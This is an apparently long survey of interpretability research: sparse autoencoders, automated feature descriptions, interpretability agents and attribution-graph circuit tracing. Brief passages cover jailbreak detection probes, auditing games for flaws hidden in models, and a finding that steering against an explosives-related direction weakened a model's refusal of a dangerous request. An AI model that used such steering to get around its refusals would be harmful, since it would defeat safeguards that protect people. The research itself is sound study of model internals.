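In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 features, and the largest had 131,072. One feature responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. One researcher rated a sample of features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on a 14-point scale for how well a single explanation fitted each. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues obtained similar results in small language models the same year.

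A one-layer transformer is much simpler than a commercial model, so it was unclear whether the method would scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for code errors, flattery and deception. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of the bridge, though the SAE's training data contained only text.

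They then tested whether such features affect the model's behavior by clamping them, which means holding a feature's activation at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. The SAE first computes the features z and the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. The researcher changes entry f of z to α, reconstructs the activation from the altered z, and adds e back. Everything except feature f cancels out, so the result is

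h + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore a form of steering in which the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. The experiment gave causal evidence that the feature's label was right, which human ratings could not provide. But it didn't compare the SAE with other ways to get this result, such as steering with a difference of means or asking Claude to keep mentioning the bridge.

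SAEs soon became the main tool of mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia displayed the SAEs' features with automatically written labels. Creating Gemma Scope took more than a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Other researchers could then use Gemma Scope to test SAEs against methods that need less computing power, without training SAEs themselves.

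### Defects in the dictionaries

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers can measure how much the errors hurt a model's performance by replacing its activations with the reconstructions and running the rest of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Some of what GPT-4 uses was therefore missing from the SAE's features, and a researcher who reads only those features cannot see it.

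Many features are also dead, meaning they almost never activate. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE can be dead. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. Features can die when the penalty is too strong early in training, or when other features already cover the common patterns. One remedy is to restart dead features periodically, using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

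The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. A single feature for the word "bank" in a small SAE may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one, which is an improvement. It may also split into several features that all detect "bank" in slightly different contexts. The training loss does not determine the right level of detail.

Absorption is a more serious problem when a feature is used as a detector. Suppose a model has a direction s for "this word starts with S" and a perpendicular direction t for the word "short", both of length 1. Its activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE could learn s and t as two features, with a penalty of 2λ on this word. It could instead learn s and a feature with direction (s + t)/√2, which alone reconstructs the activation on "short" perfectly, with a penalty of 1.41λ. If the penalty counts active features,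 it falls from two to one. The loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short" but still activates on other words beginning with S. Someone reading that feature's strongest examples would see nothing wrong. Researchers can find these failures by training a linear probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe detects it but the feature is inactive.

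Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can also learn different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features appear in both. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. This matters for safety because dangerous behavior may be rare.

Existing theory guarantees that dictionary learning can recover the true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular. The features of language models probably overlap too much for this guarantee to apply. Some researchers now fine-tune a language model and its SAE together to keep the directions perpendicular. This makes the decomposition unique, but the features then explain the modified model rather than the original.

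An SAE is thus better described as one of several possible summaries of a model's activations than as a list of its true features. The summary could still be useful, and in early 2025 researchers began comparing SAEs with other methods for the same tasks.

### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to include it. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of the four layers, they sampled 500 concepts from the labels of the SAE features, so every concept supposedly had a feature. The other trained methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. A language model had written most of these examples.

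The detection test included difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean

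3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the concept scores nothing, as does a string of repetitions about the concept. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
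| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

In the prompting row, a language model judged whether the concept was present (detection) and wrote an instruction to include it (steering). Prompting steered far better than the SAEs, and even subtracting two averages beat the SAEs on both tasks.

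Using training examples instead of labels to choose each SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Bad labels therefore caused part of the failure, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, so the detection task may not require much understanding. Choosing features with training examples did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for linear probes, which were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. This fits Marks and Tegmark's argument that the best direction for classifying is not the best one for intervening.

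Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAEs had done badly because of how people labeled their features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with its topics. For each SAE feature, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. On several forums, the matched features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still steered the model better, and it also improved with the new labels.

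This supports the claim that SAE features can have the effects that good labels predict. The comparison with LoRA is less even, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that SAE features matched well, and their LoRA score came from different concepts. They suggest that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" and think it is mainly valuable for research, where researchers can use it to check whether a feature's label is correct.

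### Probing with few or flawed examples

A better reason to expect SAEs to help with probing was that they could reduce the number of weights a probe has to fit. An ordinary linear probe has thousands, one for each dimension of the activation. If an SAE has already found the relevant concept, a probe can read just a few of its features, and may be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

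Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods that worked directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

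With so many methods, some SAE probe will win on some datasets by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a probe for each dataset as a practitioner would, by picking the method that did best on validation data, and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding them should improve the average test result.

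With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they made the conditions harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

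Logistic regression also did better overall on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. The SAE probes did worse partly because they used irrelevant features. A probe for whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" used a feature for materials in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the features by relevance and the probe kept only the top one, its AUROC rose by 0.024. The same change raised AUROC by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment.

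Kantamneni and colleagues could also use ordinary probes to find mislabeled data and misleading correlations, tasks for which the SAE probes had looked useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, suggests that reconstruction error, which developers had used as a main measure of progress, may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

### Harmful requests and random networks

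In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes to do this and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it handled similar examples, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks.

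Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A full linear probe also generalized worse when given the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Because of these and other results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Heap and colleagues (2025) questioned the evidence that had made SAEs attractive. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would activate. These predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

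A random network's activations still depend on the input tokens, so a feature can respond to one word and have an easily described meaning. A high score for a feature's description therefore doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. The human ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* don't show this either, because they compared features with neurons in the same trained network.

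### What the negative results count against

Sam Marks, coauthor of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputed Smith and colleagues' conclusion. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly, a sparse probe on its features might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. A negative result would count against interpretability in general, at least for this task, and not against SAEs in particular. He also pointed out that a linear probe is not an interpretability method when people use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from its direction.

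A coauthor of the DeepMind post replied that the harmful-intent result was only one reason for the change of priorities. The others were that SAEs had failed on several tasks, defects such as absorption kept appearing, and the few successes seemed contrived. The coauthor added that a small disadvantage might be acceptable, but SAEs did so much worse than probes that they seemed not to have found the right concepts.

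Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A feature that tracks what the model treats as harmful could be a poor classifier of what people labeled harmful, but still be the right one for predicting refusals. The harmful-intent experiment can't distinguish this from an SAE that has missed the concept. Using SAE features to predict the model's own behavior would be a better test.

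Marks thinks interpretability is most promising when no available data separates the concept of interest from another one. He gave the example of a classifier that learns to predict people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which profession and gender always go together. The labels can't show which one the classifier should rely on, but a person can inspect the SAE features it uses and remove those for gender, as Marks and others did in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise in practice, since developers could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

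The disagreement depends partly on what people hoped SAEs would do. Some wanted to list every feature of a model and check that none was dangerous, which requires a complete and accurate dictionary. The defects of SAEs are a severe problem for that plan. Marks never expected that much and was content with a method that groups activations into roughly meaningful clusters.

### Generating hypotheses

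Both sides agreed that SAEs can suggest explanations that nobody had thought of. Unlike a probe, an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts from unlabeled data. A researcher can then test the promising ones by other means, so a missing or badly labeled feature does less harm than it would in a monitor. The DeepMind coauthor thought most of the good applications were of this kind. It was still unclear whether SAEs did this better than methods that need fewer resources, such as asking a language model to read the transcripts.

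SAEs have also had some success in controlling what models do. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and others in which removing SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when labeled data was scarce. But they also cite a study by Farrell and others in which SAEs were worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge.

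Anthropic continued to use SAE features to investigate its models, including in auditing games, where researchers search for a flaw that others have hidden in a model. The number of features is a problem in this work. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply has 25,000 feature activations to examine, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, addressed this by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in each conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. The same reply then has about 50 feature activations in total. They trained this SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, using a large set of real conversations. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest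 features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a strong feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of features on many turns. Given only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal particular words. Asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The better kind of SAE therefore depends on whether an investigator wants to know what was said or what kind of exchange it was. These preliminary tests only compared the SAEs with each other, so they do not show whether an investigator would learn more from either than from reading the conversation.

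## Having language models describe neurons and features, 2023 to 2026

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method for neurons before SAEs became popular. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

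### Explain, simulate and score

The method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in detail:

1. Explain. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, pick the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly, and show GPT-4 the activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Simulate. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
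3. Score. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and 0 everywhere else.

| | Don't | stop | now | . | The | bus | stop | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
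| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "*stop* after *don't*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description "the word *stop*" is too broad and scores 0.65. "*Stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, since it leaves out "won't stop", but it scores 1 because this text doesn't contain that phrase. The broad description would also score 1 without the sentence about the bus stop.

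OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, even on a mixture of random texts and texts chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

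Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, alternately rewriting the description and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions had an average score of 0.718. This fits the view that single neurons are often the wrong unit, but a search that maximizes the score should find high-scoring directions anyway.

A correlation doesn't show whether a description captures the neuron's effect on the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed:

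score = 1 − (change using predictions) / (change using the neuron's average)

This score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than a constant. It took too much compute to use widely, so most of the published scores are correlations. The descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on periods might make a capital letter more likely next or help count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

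### Errors behind a high score

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, taken from the about 1,700 (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. Huang and colleagues also collected words that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted its description.

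On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and the description covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron described as activating on days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron described as activating on reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

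Descriptions with these errors can still get high scores because GPT-4's score used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does. The description will usually get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

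Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. For example, if certain neurons carry the location in the prompt "The capital of Canada is", patching in their activations from a prompt about another country should make the model name that country's capital. On most tasks, patching the neurons whose descriptions best fitted the concept had about as much effect as patching the same number of random neurons. Neurons chosen by directly measuring their responses to relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layers contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions did not reliably identify them.

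Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a programming language instead, so that everyone would agree on what they predict.

### Cheaper scores for SAE features

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with simpler tasks. In detection, a language model reads a description and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads texts with some words marked, and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. Embedding takes even less compute,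 using a small model to turn the description and the texts into vectors. The score measures whether the description is closer to the activating texts than to the others.

The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, using Llama 70B for the first three methods. It also gives the correlation between each score and people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
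|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cheaper version | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Detection and fuzzing can both miss errors in a description. Detection doesn't require the description to identify the right word. For the "stop" neuron, "prohibitions and refusals" might pick out many of the right texts without specifying the word. Fuzzing can fail to reveal that a description omits the context required for the neuron to activate. For example, the description "the word *stop*" is enough to choose the right word in "Don't stop now".

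Detection can also fail to show that this description is too broad, because random texts seldom contain "stop". In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts, if only one inactive text contains the word, the description classifies 199 of the 200 correctly. In a July 2024 post on the same project, EleutherAI, a research group, proposed using texts that activate similar features as harder negative examples. It also had a language model write ten new texts from each description, and for a significant fraction of descriptions these texts did not activate the feature. The post reported that the scoring model was very bad at rejecting wrongly marked words in fuzzing, even though the wrong words were random.

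The choice of examples affects the description as well as its score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest activations were concise but worked poorly on weaker ones, a problem that scoring only on the strongest activations would have hidden. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range were sometimes too broad.

Some features have no simple description in terms of the input. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no obvious pattern. For such features, Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a description when given text generated with the feature turned up. They compared interventions of equal strength, because a very strong one could force the model to repeat a few words, which would make the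 effect trivial to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so a feature that looks uninterpretable may be describable by its effects.

### Scores that change on a second try

Researchers also use these scores to compare SAEs, which requires each feature to get a similar score every time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this by rescoring features after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Reliability is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time. It is around 0 if a feature's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table shows results for an SAE trained on Apertus-8B.

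| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Model writing the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed with rewording, but choosing different texts from the same collection changed them almost completely. Under both scores, the ten best features for one choice of texts overlapped with the ten best for another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test, was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

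A feature that responds to a specialized kind of text may deserve different scores on different collections, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. The average over all features was much steadier than the individual scores, so a steady average doesn't show that the ranking of features is reliable. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation, so a difference in scores between two papers' SAEs may come from the choice of texts.

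### Agents that run experiments

By 2024, writing descriptions for a million features cost about $200, according to Paulo and colleagues. Checking the descriptions by detection cost roughly 30 times as much, and detection does not test what a feature causes. Finding exceptions to a description, or the feature's effect on the model, takes experiments designed for that feature. Researchers began giving this work to agents, which are language models that can use tools and decide what to do next.

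*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image-recognition networks. MAIA can look up the images that activate a neuron most, and can generate and edit images. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can remove the grass and measure the activation again. Human judges compared descriptions of artificial neurons for which the correct description was known. They clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-shot system, and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools.

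In another experiment, MAIA picked out neurons that responded to a dog breed regardless of the background. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a classifier using only these neurons did better on test images than one using all the neurons. This is stronger evidence for the descriptions than a judge's preference, because bad descriptions would have led to a worse choice of neurons.

These experiments are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using GPT-4o to describe 100 neurons cost about $65 for one image network and $116 for another. About 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second got no description on the first run.

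Researchers then built agents to interpret language models, including ones that the company Goodfire used to run open-ended interpretability experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also automated the search for features worth describing. Their system compares groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish ones, to find features that are more active on one group. A second agent then writes texts that should activate a feature and similar texts that shouldn't, measures the activations, and revises its description. In one case, it replaced "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" with a description that mentioned informal French, the feature's main trigger.

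Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used seven scores to rank each feature's original description against up to four revisions. A revision came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if there were four revisions and all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce, and the GPT-4o mini result is worse. One of the seven scores also seems poorly designed, since a description scores higher when a judge accepts randomly highlighted words as the cause of the activation.

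The system also found a direction related to explosives. Steering against it made Gemma 2 2B less likely to refuse a dangerous request, without affecting its response to a harmless request or its refusal of an unrelated one. This is causal evidence, but it comes from only a few prompts.

### Grading agents against known answers

Agents can also try to explain the parts of a circuit that researchers have already located. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component. It matched the published explanations about as often as Claude did when given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one pass. The paper warned that models may remember published circuits, and it also found errors in the published explanations. Researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token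 head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Compiled programs provide better reference answers for checking explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small models from InterpBench. Each was trained to follow the steps of a program compiled with Tracr, but has more realistic weights than Tracr produces. Because each component corresponds to a variable in the program, Khan and colleagues could write down the correct role of all 163 components. For example, in the model that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", an MLP detects each "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

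The HyVE agent receives a circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It examines each component, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then assigns the component to one of five categories, describes its role, and states the whole circuit's task. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. People rated the test plans for a sample of 17 components.

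| Model running HyVE | Correct category | Description of role (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code ran without error | Test plan (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The categories are easier to guess than they look, since always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions measure understanding better, and even the best model averaged only 0.59 on them.

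The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, but they failed more often when testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Other tests ran but did not address the claim. For example, in a circuit that detects spam keywords, an agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier words. The agent planned to disable part of the MLP and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the MLP mattered, but not that it combined information.

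An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did when both used the same language model, but its descriptions of the components were worse. It intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the model, and in the remaining 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

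Compiled programs are simpler than what large models learn, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the circuit's ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and two partly right, often because it assumed that a component helped produce the answer when its activation was only correlated with the answer.

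## Tracing circuits through features: attribution graphs and sparse models, 2024 to 2026

SAEs gave researchers units for describing activations, but not the connections between those units. Suppose one SAE finds the features A and B before an MLP, another finds the feature C after it, and the MLP computes

C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

If A has strength 1 and B is inactive, C is 0, and removing A changes nothing. If A and B both have strength 1, C is 1, and removing A sets C to 0. No single number describes the connection from A to C, because A's effect on C depends on B.

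In 2024, Marks and others built circuits from SAE features, using gradients to estimate the connections, as attribution patching does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that these circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behavior.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it learns to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing activations. It is therefore a much wider MLP with few neurons active on any given input. Researchers hope that these neurons, called features, are easier to understand than the original ones.

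Dunefsky and others used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024. A transcoder's features replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so they influence features in later layers only through the residual stream and the attention heads. If one feature writes the vector d to the stream and a later feature reads along the vector e, the stream connects them with a weight of d·e, whatever else is active.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in layer 1 alone. But the longer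 graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which was not visible in the shorter one. If these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents how the model works.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one in six steps:

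1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's imitation of it. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream at their values from this run. Add the difference between each MLP's true output and the imitation as an "error node".
3. Calculate the edges between active features, input tokens, error nodes and output logits.
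4. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The replacement model from step 1 is not very accurate. For an 18-layer research model, with the largest transcoder (10 million features), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

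After step 2, the output matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The features could still compute the result differently from the original MLPs.

Fixing the attention patterns makes every connection between features linear. If a source feature at position j writes d, and a target feature at position i reads along e, a head that attends from i to j contributes A(i,j) · e·(M d) to the weight between them. Adding up all such routes, including those through several heads, gives the connecting weight w. The edge is then

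edge = activation of the source × w

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether it activates. Here is an example with invented numbers for a feature that makes the model output "Austin":

| Source | Activation | w | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.2 |
| Total input | | | 2.0 |

"Texas" supplies 60% of this feature's input, and 10% remains unexplained.

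Pruning requires a measure of each node's influence on the output, which is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the node to the output. A path's strength is the product of the shares of input supplied by its edges. Suppose the "Texas" feature supplies 60% of the input to the "say Austin" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the "Austin" logit. If "Texas" also supplies 20% of the logit's input directly, its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The calculation uses the absolute values of any negative edges.

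By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. In one example, the default left 55 nodes, while a more cautious setting left 236.

Grouping features into supernodes takes judgment. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this completion, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case.

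### Checking the graph

In the last step, researchers usually reverse the sign of a supernode's activations in the original model and see how later features and the output change. Ameisen and colleagues also ablated individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' predicted effects on other features and the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good for a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

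These tests are less demanding than they may seem. Researchers usually changed several features at once, mainly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by redirecting attention.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then the capital.

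In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for outputting a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for outputting a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for outputting a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

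When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in the original prompt with "California" features from a version that said "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the two-step explanation better than the inhibition experiments do, because the explanation predicts this particular answer, while damaging a model can change its answer in many ways. Some substitutions needed stronger interventions, notably when the new place was not a US state.

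### Planning a rhyme

The next case tested whether a model that outputs one token at a time can prepare for a later one. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, rather than only when Haiku reached the last word.

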